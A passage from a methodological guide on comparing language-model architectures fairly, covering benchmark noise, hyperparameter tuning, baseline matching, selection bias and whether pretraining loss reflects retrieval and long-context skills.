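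When averaging checkpoints to compare two designs, it is safer to use a few saved after the learning rate has almost stopped falling. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a comparison protocol that uses only the final checkpoint of each training stage, because rankings can reverse while the learning rate falls. In its runs, the rate falls over the last 20% of updates. Including checkpoints from that period in the average could favour the design that was ahead before the reversal. Magnusson and colleagues found that unfinished runs gave decisions as good as finished runs that used the same compute, but all their models had the same architecture, so this may not hold when architectures differ.

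### Checking the ranking before using it for architectures

All the evidence on decision accuracy above comes from models that differ in their training text. Some of those collections contain more educational pages or more code than others, so tests of knowledge separate the models easily. Architectures trained on the same text may score much closer together on such tests but differ more in other ways. For example, linear models are weak at retrieving facts from a passage. A benchmark could therefore have a high ratio for comparing data and a low one for comparing architectures, or the reverse. Nobody has published a set of models like DataDecide's in which the architecture varies instead.

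The definition of signal is also a problem because it uses only the highest and lowest scores. If the weakest of the five models in the example had scored 34 instead of 40, the ratio would have risen from 7 to 19, but the benchmark would be no better at separating the other four. Even with a ratio of 10 among 25 models, adjacent models in the ranking are only 0.4 noise standard deviations apart on average. Adding models also tends to widen the range by chance. If final scores vary as much as checkpoints do, the average ratio will be about 2.3 for five identical designs and about 3.9 for 25.

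Heineman and colleagues tried about twenty measures of spread and kept the range because it predicted decision accuracy best, but the standard deviation did almost equally well (an R² of 0.566 against 0.569). For a handful of designs the standard deviation is the better choice, after subtracting the part that noise contributes:

(true spread between designs)² ≈ variance of the designs' average scores − s²/S

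Here s is the run-to-run standard deviation and S is the number of seeds per design. If the scores of five designs with one run each have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and s is 1.0, the true spread is about √(1.44 − 1.00), or 0.66 points, and noise accounts for more than two thirds of the observed variance. The estimate is rough with only five designs. If the value under the square root is negative, the benchmark has shown no difference beyond noise.

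A team can get these scores by training established designs, such as a Transformer, Mamba2, GLA and GDN, at the planned size. A useful addition is a pair with a known large difference, such as GLA with and without its short convolution. A benchmark that cannot separate those two is unlikely to detect a subtler change in the same ability.

The team should also make sure that bits per byte measures the same thing for every design. An ordinary language model gives the exact probability of an answer, while researchers often score diffusion models with a bound on that probability, which makes them look worse. When Wang and colleagues replaced the bound with an exact calculation for the same trained models, they estimated that a standard diffusion model needs 12.8 times as much compute as an ordinary one to match it, down from 17.8 times.

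### Fixing the list before the comparison

Reasonable choices about scoring can decide which model wins. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. One set-up used accuracy and the cloze format. The other used the probability of the correct answer and the standard multiple-choice format, and combined the tasks differently. The two set-ups disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models, and the winner under one came last under the other. A researcher who chooses the scoring after seeing the results could make almost any of these models look best.

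Qian and colleagues compare evaluation set-ups by asking whether scores rise during training, exceed chance and rank models in a stable order. Scoring models by the probability they gave the correct answer did better than other scoring rules in 93% of comparisons across 26 models with 2 billion parameters, and in 63% for three larger models. Five worked examples in the prompt usually did better than none, and several wordings of the prompt did better than one. A set-up can pass all these checks and still measure only a narrow skill, so the researcher has to judge separately whether the benchmark suits the question.

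The following steps settle the list before the new design has any scores:

1. Write down which abilities the new design should change and choose candidate benchmarks for each. Record the format, the scoring rule and the prompts.
2. Score the baseline and a few established designs at the planned size and training length. Remove any benchmark on which they are within about three standard errors of guessing or close to the maximum, unless another format or bits per byte solves the problem.
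3. Check that the baseline's score improves during training. In Madaan and colleagues' models, the rank correlation between training progress and score was 0.95 for the cloze format of MMLU and 0.09 for the standard one.
4. Estimate the spread between designs and the run-to-run noise, and keep the benchmarks with the highest ratios. Select subtasks only with models that will not be part of the comparison.
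5. Choose one main score and decide how to combine the benchmarks. If an important benchmark is very noisy, report it separately, as the developers of *Olmo 3* did with CruxEval, a test of predicting what a program will do.
6. Decide which checkpoints to average, and use the same ones for every design.
7. Set aside a few benchmarks to score only after making the decision. The Olmo 3 team held back four, to guard against tuning its models to the benchmarks it checked every day.
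8. Calculate the smallest detectable difference for the main score, and change the list or the number of runs if it is too large. Then save a dated copy of the plan and start training.

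## Tuning and matching the models before comparing them

Running more seeds cannot fix a comparison when one design has poor hyperparameters. Suppose two designs can reach the same loss, but the researcher trains the baseline at a learning rate that raises its loss by 0.03 nats. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.008 nats between seeds, five runs of each design will show a gap of about 0.03 nats with a standard error of 0.005, so the gap is six times its standard error. Repeating the experiment with new seeds will produce the gap again.

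### Gains that came from weak baselines

The best evidence on this problem comes from research on optimizers, the algorithms that decide how each batch of text changes the parameters. Most language models are trained with AdamW, and papers on newer optimizers often claim that they reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. None was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

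Many earlier papers copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the recipe's learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most claimed for its rivals. The paper that introduced Soap, a newer optimizer, was among the few whose authors tuned the baseline independently. Its claimed speed-up of 1.4 times was closer to what Wen and colleagues measured than the other papers' claims were.

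Giving every optimizer the same settings can also make the comparison unfair. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, so a shared value of 0.1 would have put Kron and Lion at a disadvantage. Small departures from an optimizer's best settings often reversed the ranking.

Even a careful ranking of optimizers may hold only under the conditions tested. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, while a concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues found the opposite. Wen's team attributes most of the disagreement to batch size, which was at least 400,000 tokens in its experiments and at most 100,000 in the most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov's team. Researchers also disagree about whether newer optimizers lose their advantage as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains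 of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports gains that persist across model sizes when hyperparameters are transferred properly.

Weak baselines were a problem before this generation of models. In 2019, LAMB's developers claimed that their optimizer beat Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, at training BERT with batches of 16,384 examples or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) tuned Adam's learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and momentum settings, and beat LAMB's published results in the same number of steps. Architecture comparisons have the same problem. When Allen-Zhu tuned GLA and GDN at academic scale, both scored higher than in the papers that introduced them.

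### How many settings to try

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning small models need. They trained Transformers of 4 million to 268 million parameters with random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They then tried to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the best achievable loss from model size and the amount of training text. With 4 combinations per model size they found no law, and 16 were too few to estimate one. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of larger models.

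Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. If a share q of settings is good, the chance that k random settings include at least one good one is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Four settings therefore have a 28% chance of including a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. A 95% chance requires 37 settings at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

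These shares depend on how widely the researcher searches. Lourie and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, a ten-thousandfold range, and someone who starts from a good published recipe will need fewer attempts. But 0.1 bits per character is a loose target. At about four characters per token, it equals roughly 0.28 nats per token, nine times the 0.031 lead that shrank when Hu and colleagues stored the baseline's weights at higher precision. Two settings can both meet this target and still differ by far more than two similar architectures do.

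Thorough searches are practical on small models. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, the compute for one run grows with the square of the model's size. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million. A researcher can therefore do most of the tuning on small models and make only modest adjustments at the size of the real comparison.

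Wen and colleagues used a systematic version of this approach. For each optimizer, they started from settings close to the published ones and tried a range of values for one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, then moved to the next hyperparameter, and repeated the cycle until no change met that threshold. In one AdamW search, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. On larger models, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or training length. They then fitted formulas to those values to predict the settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the loss from a full search at that size. The method can miss improvements that require changing two hyperparameters together, which a random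 search may find.

### Dividing runs between tuning and seeds

As an invented example, suppose a researcher has enough compute for 40 runs of each of two equally good designs, and uses some for a random search over settings and the rest to repeat the best setting with new seeds. The losses of random settings are spread evenly between the best achievable loss and 0.3 nats above it. After M settings, the best one found is on average 0.3/(M + 1) nats above the optimum, and this gap varies between searches by almost as much as its average. Trying the same number of settings for both designs cancels the average gap from the comparison, but chance can still bring one search closer to the optimum than the other.

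With a standard deviation of 0.008 nats between seeds, the gap between the designs has these standard errors:

| Settings tried per design | Seeds per design | Standard error from seeds alone (nats) | Standard error including tuning luck (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.002 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| 35 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 39 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

With 30 seeds, a significance test would be based on the 0.002 and would leave out an error 17 times as large. The best split here is about 35 settings and 5 seeds. If a good starting recipe narrows the range of losses from 0.3 to 0.03 nats, the best split is about 20 settings and 20 seeds. The calculation ignores seed noise during the search, though this noise can lead the researcher to pick a slightly worse setting.

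In a real experiment the range is unknown, but the researcher can plot the lowest loss found so far against the number of settings tried. While the curve is still falling by more than the run-to-run noise, more tuning is probably a better use of runs than more seeds. Once the curve flattens for both designs, the remaining runs should be used for more seeds.

### Testing a change without retuning

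Some researchers keep the hyperparameters fixed to find out whether a change helps when someone simply adds it to an existing model. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google (2021) tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer this way. They rebuilt all of them in one codebase, on a model with 223 million parameters, and measured run-to-run noise by training each version five times for an eighth of the full length. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement.

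The changes that helped were mostly minor, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Others had originated in the same codebase. Coding mistakes could explain the failures, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations. All six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. The team suspects that many published gains depend on details of the original implementation.

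Fixed settings also favour the baseline if earlier researchers chose them for a similar model. The experiment shows that most of the changes were not improvements a developer could adopt without further work, though some might have helped if the settings had been tuned for each change.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters, again without tuning each one. After allowing for the number of comparisons, they report that two changes significantly improved the average score on 12 benchmarks, Softpick by 0.9 points and HybridNorm by 0.7. Their significance test treats the baseline's standard deviation as exact, although it comes from only three seeds. A Welch's test on three seeds of Softpick gives a p-value of 0.0053, which is above the threshold of 0.0026 for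 19 comparisons. HybridNorm had only one run at this size.

At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm training broke down with all three seeds under the shared recipe. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different settings might have kept it stable, so their result is stronger evidence against using HybridNorm with that recipe than against the design itself.

### Matching parameters, memory and training

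Two well-tuned designs can still differ in more than the idea under test. The standard versions of GLA, GDN and Mamba2 divide their parameters differently between the layer that carries information across tokens and the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. They also have different amounts of memory. Allen-Zhu gives the figures for each block, the unit that a model repeats many times, in terms of d, the number of values that represent a token:

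| Version | Parameters in the memory layer | Parameters in the feed-forward layer | Values held in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GLA | 4d² | 8d² | 256d |
| Standard GDN | 6d² | 6d² | 384d |
| Standard Mamba2 | Two memory layers | None | 512d |
| All three after matching | 6d² | 6d² | 256d |

The standard version of GDN updates its memory differently from GLA's, but it also has 50% more memory and divides its parameters differently, so comparing the two tests all three differences at once. Allen-Zhu gave all three designs the same budgets (with a slightly larger feed-forward layer at 8 billion parameters) and the same number of heads, the parallel parts of each memory layer. He also improved GLA and GDN by shrinking a component that used up to a third of the memory layer's parameters and giving the freed parameters to the rest of the layer. He calls the improved versions GLA5 and GDN2.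 GDN2 is a different model from NVIDIA's Gated DeltaNet-2.

The three linear models also trained for the same number of steps and, at each learning rate, on identical batches in the same order. Matching models can change the design being tested. The matched Mamba2 has half as many memory layers as the standard one and has added feed-forward layers, so Allen-Zhu limits his conclusions to the matched variant.

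It is sometimes impossible to match everything. Allen-Zhu trained his Transformers and linear models on the same number of tokens, but the linear models took two to three times as many steps with smaller batches, and the smaller linear models trained on longer passages. He argues that these differences favoured the linear models. If so, they cannot explain why Transformers did better in a comparison, but they could contribute to a lead for the linear models.

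Models with the same number of parameters can differ in compute and training time. Narang and colleagues found that one change to the output layer improved the model but made it almost 40% slower. The Switch Transformer uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it had far more parameters than the baseline but used about the same number of operations. The researcher has to decide which resource matters for the intended use, match the models on it and report the others.

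Vocabulary size also matters, because a model stores parameters for every token. Allen-Zhu used a smaller vocabulary for his models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, since the larger one would have added about 394 million parameters at the smallest size. The models must also train on the same text. In tests by NVIDIA, models with 8 billion parameters scored between 53.2 and 60.1 depending on which of three web collections they trained on, a far larger spread than most architecture changes produce.

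### Crediting the right component

Even after this matching, GDN2 appeared to learn better than GLA5. Allen-Zhu then added Canon layers to every model. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks after training on a trillion tokens:

| Model size | GLA5 | GDN2 | Mamba2 | GLA5 with Canon | GDN2 with Canon | Mamba2 with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 58.1 |
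| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 67.2 |

Without Canon layers, GDN2 led GLA5 at every size, by up to 1.1 points, but with them the two were never more than 0.3 points apart. At the smallest size, GLA5 trailed Mamba2 by 1.2 points without Canon layers and led it by 1.6 points with them.

Allen-Zhu argues that much of GDN2's lead over GLA5 comes from mixing information between neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers provide directly. When both models have Canon layers, the way GDN2 corrects its memory adds little. A researcher who saw only the first three columns of scores would miss this and credit the lead to the correction. All the linear models already included one short convolution, but that much local mixing was not enough to reveal it.

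The evidence is only suggestive because Allen-Zhu did not repeat seeds. The shift from a 1.1-point lead for GDN2 to a 0.3-point lead for GLA5 depends on four noisy scores. If each score has a standard deviation of s, the shift has a standard error of 2s, compared with 1.4s for a gap between two runs. The 1.4-point shift would be significant only if s were below about 0.36 points, and nobody has measured s for these models. The training-loss curves also support the shift, since GLA5's loss stayed above GDN2's at every size without Canon layers but nearly matched it when both models had them. However, GDN2 with Canon layers still led by a point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters.

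Hu and colleagues found similar misattributions in five methods whose gains had been credited to orthogonality, which requires the rows of a weight matrix to be at right angles to one another. In StelLA, the fine-tuning method among the five, fixing only the length of the rows raised accuracy by 2.1 points, and adding the right angles lowered it by 0.09 points. When a new design contains two changes, the researcher should train versions with neither change, each one alone, and both. This takes four sets of runs instead of two, but without them the researcher can't tell which change produced the gain.

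### The best of several noisy runs

Tuning can introduce a bias of its own, because the run with the best score is often partly lucky. If several runs have the same long-run average and their scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will exceed that average by the following amount:

| Number of runs | Expected excess of the best run (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
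| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A researcher who reports the best of three runs of a new design against a single run of the baseline should expect a lead of 0.85 standard deviations even if the designs are equal. If the researcher tries ten settings for the new design and three for the baseline, the expected lead is 0.69 standard deviations. These figures assume the settings are equally good. When one is clearly better than the rest, luck has less influence on the choice and the bias is smaller.

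Equal numbers of runs cancel the bias from selecting each design's best run only if the designs are equally noisy, because selection raises a noisier design's score more. Allen-Zhu's summary tables give each task's best score across two or three learning rates. GLA5 and GDN2 had the same number of learning rates at each size, so most of the bias should cancel between them. But at the two smaller sizes, the linear models had three and the Transformers had two, which could give the linear models an advantage of up to 0.28 standard deviations. Allen-Zhu also publishes every run separately, so readers can check whether a lead depends on the selection.

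Choosing the best run separately for each benchmark inflates the average score much more than choosing one run for all of them. If 13 benchmarks each have independent noise of 1 point, taking the best of three runs on every benchmark raises the average by 0.85 points. Choosing the single run with the highest average raises it by only 0.85/√13, or 0.23 points, because averaging the benchmarks within each run cancels much of the noise.

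To avoid the bias, the researcher should choose the settings with one set of runs and compare the designs with another. Both designs get the same number of tuning runs over ranges of similar width, and the researcher picks the best settings for each by the same score, such as loss on held-out text. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, the researcher has to widen the range and give the other design the same number of extra runs. The researcher then trains each design again with its best settings and new seeds, and compares only those new runs, because including the tuning run in the average would bring back part of the bias.

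Fresh seeds give a fair estimate of the chosen setting's score, but they cannot show whether the search missed a better setting. An equal search may also be less adequate for a design that is harder to tune. When Lourie and colleagues compared two Transformer variants, they tried up to four times as many settings for the more sensitive one. Comparing the tuned baseline with results from other laboratories is a useful check. Allen-Zhu's standard Transformer with 8 billion parameters scored 2.5 points higher than one that NVIDIA had trained on the same text for the same number of tokens, so a weak baseline is unlikely to explain gains over it.

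## Deciding whether loss and standard benchmarks measure the right skills

After tuning and matching both models, the researcher still has to choose a score to compare them by. Pretraining loss is the most precise option. In the ten-seed comparison of four small architectures, it separated every pair of designs, while BLiMP left most pairs unresolved. Held-out text also supplies millions of predictions to average over, so the choice of test text adds little noise. But this precision is useful only if the design with the lower loss is also better at the model's intended task, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

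### The case for ranking designs by loss

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested whether models with the same loss also do equally well on benchmarks. They trained Llama, a Transformer, and Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba2, at about 420 million parameters on three text collections. With published models added, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each one they measured the loss on held-out text and the loss on the correct answers to nine multiple-choice tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and both halves of ARC. The checkpoints of each configuration followed a curve:

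test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the configuration could reach on the text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted numbers. A change shifts the curve if it alters what a model can do at a given loss. If it only speeds up learning, the checkpoints move along the same curve.

Changing the training text moved the curve a long way, while switching between Llama and Mamba hardly moved it. Model size, passage length and optimizer settings had no visible effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture for its training efficiency without harming performance on other tasks.

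Lourie and colleagues build their method for small experiments on this result. If equal loss means equal ability, a design that reaches every loss with less compute also acquires every ability with less compute, and researchers do not need to know in advance which abilities will matter. They advise checking the assumption in each project, since scoring a few benchmarks takes far less compute than pretraining. In their own check, they compared two Transformers that differ in where they place normalization, the step that keeps the values inside the network in a stable range. They plotted accuracy against loss at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using models whose depth and width also varied. Both designs followed the same trend on each test.

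That check is limited. The six tests were the two halves of ARC, BoolQ, MMLU, OpenBookQA and PIQA, and models this small usually score near chance on some of them. Two designs that both score at chance will follow the same trend whatever their loss. The comparison of Llama with Mamba is better evidence, because those designs differ much more and because loss on the correct answer still varies when accuracy is at chance. Neither study included a test that requires finding a fact in a long passage.

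### How closely the results match at equal loss

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared individual models after about 8 billion tokens. In each pair below, Llama and Mamba had the same loss on held-out text from their own training collection:

| Training text | Model | Text loss | ARC Easy loss | MMLU loss | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
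| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

The averages are close, but the FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46 in loss on ARC Easy. A Mamba model with an eighth fewer parameters had a loss only 0.15 higher on that test. Mamba also led on ARC Easy in the smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu, but not in the larger pairs trained on other text. With only one model of each kind, some of this may be luck.

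The study compared these differences with the effect of the training text and found them small. But a researcher choosing between architectures trains both on the same text, so that large effect is absent and the researcher has to measure the small departures from the curve. The rule also has known exceptions. One group of published models lay clearly off the curve, possibly because they use the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. Earlier work found another exception in models that start shallow and gain layers during training.

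### How an average can hide a weakness

Loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them test any particular skill. If a share φ of the tokens depends on a skill, the gap in loss between two designs is

overall gap = φ × (gap on those tokens) + (1 − φ) × (gap on the rest)

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured the parts of this sum for recall. When a passage mentions "Tim Rice" and later repeats "Tim", a model can predict "Rice" by looking back. They counted a token as recall if it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the passage but was uncommon in the training text. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the Pile but accounted for 82% of the average gap in loss between Transformers and gated convolutions, a family of designs that use less compute and preceded Mamba2 and GDN.

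On recall tokens, a Transformer with 125 million parameters had a loss of 0.77 nats, and Hyena, a gated convolution with 158 million, had a loss of 1.61. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 46% and 20% for the correct token. Because recall tokens make up only 6.4% of all tokens, the gap of 0.84 nats adds only about 0.054 to the overall loss. Hyena was very slightly better on all other tokens. A Transformer with 70 million parameters still beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion on recall tokens, so greater size did not remove the weakness.

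This result partly supports both positions. Ranking the designs by overall loss gave the same order as ranking them by recall, so loss does contain some information about such skills. But a design with Hyena's recall would need to be only about 0.06 nats better on the remaining tokens to match the Transformer's overall loss. A researcher who compared only overall loss would then call the two designs equal, despite their difference in recall.

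### Retrieving a birth year

Allen-Zhu argues that something like this has happened with newer linear models. He objects to relying on pretraining loss because it averages over the whole corpus, and to relying on standard benchmarks because they mostly test knowledge stored in a model's parameters. His models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had these scores:

| Model | Average of 13 benchmarks | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | JRT | BabiLong |
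|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.9 | 9.60 | 64.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama with Canon | 67.7 | 9.19 | 64.8 | 55.3 |
| Mamba2 | 67.3 | 9.36 | 61.4 | 39.2 |
| Mamba2 with Canon | 67.2 | 9.32 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| GLA5 | 67.6 | 9.47 | 61.0 | 44.8 |
| GLA5 with Canon | 68.0 | 9.22 | 61.7 | 42.2 |
| GDN2 | 68.0 | 9.38 | 61.3 | 42.7 |
| GDN2 with Canon | 68.2 | 9.20 | 62.1 | 44.8 |

All six linear models beat the plain Llama on both the benchmark average and perplexity. But all six did worse than it on JRT, where the answers are in a supplied passage, and on BabiLong, where facts are scattered through irrelevant text.

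Those two tests also involve reading comprehension or reasoning, so Allen-Zhu wrote a simpler one. The prompt gives the birth years of five people in five plain sentences, spread through a chosen amount of unrelated Wikipedia text. It ends by asking for the birth year of the first person. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. He used 1,000 prompts at each length and counted an answer as correct if the model's next few tokens contained the right year. At 8 billion parameters, the results were:

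| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | At most 50.2% |

With 500 unrelated tokens, the weakest 1.3-billion-parameter linear model scored 72.5%, while the Transformers of that size again scored at least 99.5%.

At 8 billion parameters and 500 tokens, the best linear model scored only 1.3 points below the lowest-scoring Transformer. With 1,000 prompts, question noise alone gives that gap a standard error of about half a point, and Allen-Zhu did not repeat the runs with other seeds. At 2,000 tokens, the gap is almost 29 points, more than three times the largest range he saw across eight seeds on any test at academic scale. Every linear model also scored below every Transformer at each of the three model sizes, so chance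 is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Lack of memory does not explain the errors either. Each block of a linear model can hold far more than five names and years, and all the models answered almost perfectly when no text came between the facts and the question. Because the question comes last, a linear model has to keep the right facts before it has any information about which one it will need. Allen-Zhu cannot tell whether the models fail to store the year or store it and fail to read it back.

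### Why needle tests miss the gap

Researchers often test retrieval by hiding one artificial sentence, the needle, in a long text. In Allen-Zhu's version, the needle assigns a "special magic number" to a word, and the model has to repeat the number. At 500 tokens, all 24 of his configurations scored at least 99.4%. Two of his linear models trained on passages of 4,000 tokens scored 100% on one variant at 8,000 tokens.

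His explanation is that the needle stands out from the surrounding text, which makes it easy for a model to retain, while a birth year blends in. That is plausible, but the needle test also contains only one fact, while the birth-year test contains five similar ones that might interfere with each other as the text gets longer. Testing with a single birth year, or with five needles, would distinguish between the two explanations. Under either explanation, a perfect needle score is weak evidence that a model can retrieve ordinary facts. The needle test also can't rank designs that all score near the maximum.

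### Two-hop questions

A harder version of the test requires two steps. The prompt gives the birth years of three people. It then names three more people and, instead of giving their birth years, matches each one to a member of the first group who shares that year. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group, so it must find the matching person and then that person's year. Guessing scores 33.3%.

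Even when the prompt had no unrelated text and was only about 100 tokens long, every configuration except the Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored within 5 points of guessing. Those Transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 unrelated tokens removed most of their advantage. Allen-Zhu also tried hybrids of attention and linear layers. He reports that none answered reliably but does not give their scores.

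These results are consistent with the claim that equal loss means equal ability, because nearly all the models lack the ability. But they make the claim less useful, since a design that would learn two-step reasoning quickly from suitable examples looks the same here as one that never would. The prompts also contained no worked examples, so some of the failures may have occurred because the models did not recognise the task. This is less likely because Allen-Zhu got the same result with other wordings and answer formats.

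### Long passages after further training

The birth-year test compares very different designs, but Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, found a similar problem among ordinary Transformers. They trained 26 variants with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order. They then prepared each variant for long documents in the usual way, by training it for another 10 billion tokens on passages of up to 64,000 tokens.

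The variants combined four choices that developers of well-known models have made:

- normalizing the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which earlier tokens matter;
- sharing keys and values between several attention heads to save memory;
- letting most layers see only the latest 4,096 tokens;
- pretraining on passages of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

On HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The table gives the share of this variation (R²) that each measure could account for:

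| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of the long-passage training | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on WikiText before the long-passage training | 0.39 |
| Bits per byte on 16 standard benchmarks | 0.17 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens before the long-passage training | 0.32 |
| Number of the four choices in the design | 0.67 |

These values are rough because there are only 26 models, and the 95% interval around the 0.29 runs from about 0.04 to 0.59. All the variants also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. But the 26.5-point range on HELMET is large, and three representative designs kept the same ranking when Bertsch and colleagues varied the long-passage training from 1 billion to 50 billion tokens.

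The low R² values are compatible with the tight curves that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, because R² depends on how widely the losses vary. Suppose, for illustration, that designs depart from a common curve by a standard deviation of 1 point. Among checkpoints from the whole of training, differences in loss might change the expected score by a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives an R² of 10²/(10² + 1²), or 0.99. Among finished models with nearly the same loss, that standard deviation might be only 0.5 points, and R² falls to 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²), or 0.20. A researcher comparing architectures usually has finished models with similar losses, so the high R² across checkpoints gives little information about how far to trust a small difference in loss.

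The study is also relevant to the check of normalization by Lourie and colleagues. In one of the designs that Bertsch and colleagues tested, the HELMET score rose by 6 points when they removed the normalization of queries and keys and moved the other normalization steps to before each layer. Most of the gain came from removing the query and key normalization, which Lourie's team did not vary. Still, their six short tests could not have detected a difference of this kind.

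### How much the retrieval results prove

The retrieval results are a good counterexample to the claim that equal loss guarantees equal ability in everything, since all of Allen-Zhu's models at each size trained on the same text. They do not refute the narrower claim that designs with equal loss do about equally well on short questions of knowledge and common sense. His benchmark averages fit that claim quite well.

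The birth-year test is small and artificial, but results on JRT and BabiLong support the same conclusion. Allen-Zhu also reports the same pattern with cities, colleges and full birth dates in place of years. He cites earlier work in which an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens was weak at looking up numbers in a phone book.

These results don't show that linear models are worse in general, or that the weakness is permanent. Allen-Zhu does not rule out that much longer training or better text would fix it. The ranking also depends on the length of the prompt. When 5,000 unrelated tokens made the prompt longer than the passages the plain Llama was trained on, it scored at most 2.6%, and the best linear models beat it. Many developers also combine linear layers with some attention, which may do the retrieving, so poor retrieval in a purely linear model is a reason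 for them to test the hybrid rather than discard the linear layer.

### When loss is enough

Loss is enough to choose between two designs if they train on the same text, pass information between tokens in the same way and differ in loss by more than the noise. If they pass information between tokens differently, the researcher also needs to test the skill that this difference could damage.

| What differs between the designs | What to compare |
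|---|---|
| A part that processes each token separately, such as the feed-forward layer | Loss, with one or two standard benchmarks as a check |
| Attention, memory or the mixing of nearby tokens | Loss and a retrieval test at several lengths |
| Anything that could affect long documents | Loss and a long-document test after a short trial of long-passage training |
| The training text | Benchmark results, because equal loss no longer implies similar ability |

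The first row is partly a judgement, because neither study that supports using loss tested changes to the feed-forward layer separately. A ranking by loss may also hold only near the model size tested. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs and found that the best one could change with scale.

A targeted test adds little compute to an experiment because it uses models the researcher has already trained. Its difficulty should be adjustable, for example by changing the amount of unrelated text, so that scores can be kept above chance and below the maximum. The researcher can then score several checkpoints of each design and plot the results against loss. If one design scores lower than the other at the same loss, by more than the noise, its loss overstates its ability on that task relative to the other design.

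Another option is to calculate the loss only on the tokens that depend on the skill, as Arora and colleagues did for recall. This keeps much of the precision of loss without averaging in tokens that don't depend on the skill. Bertsch and colleagues found that a perplexity measure limited to tokens that depend on distant text agreed closely with HELMET.

Neither method helps if both designs lack the skill altogether, as with the two-hop questions. Even a precise measurement of the loss then can't show which design is better at that skill. The researcher would need to train the models on examples of the skill before comparing how well they learn it.

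## Using synthetic tasks to compare designs

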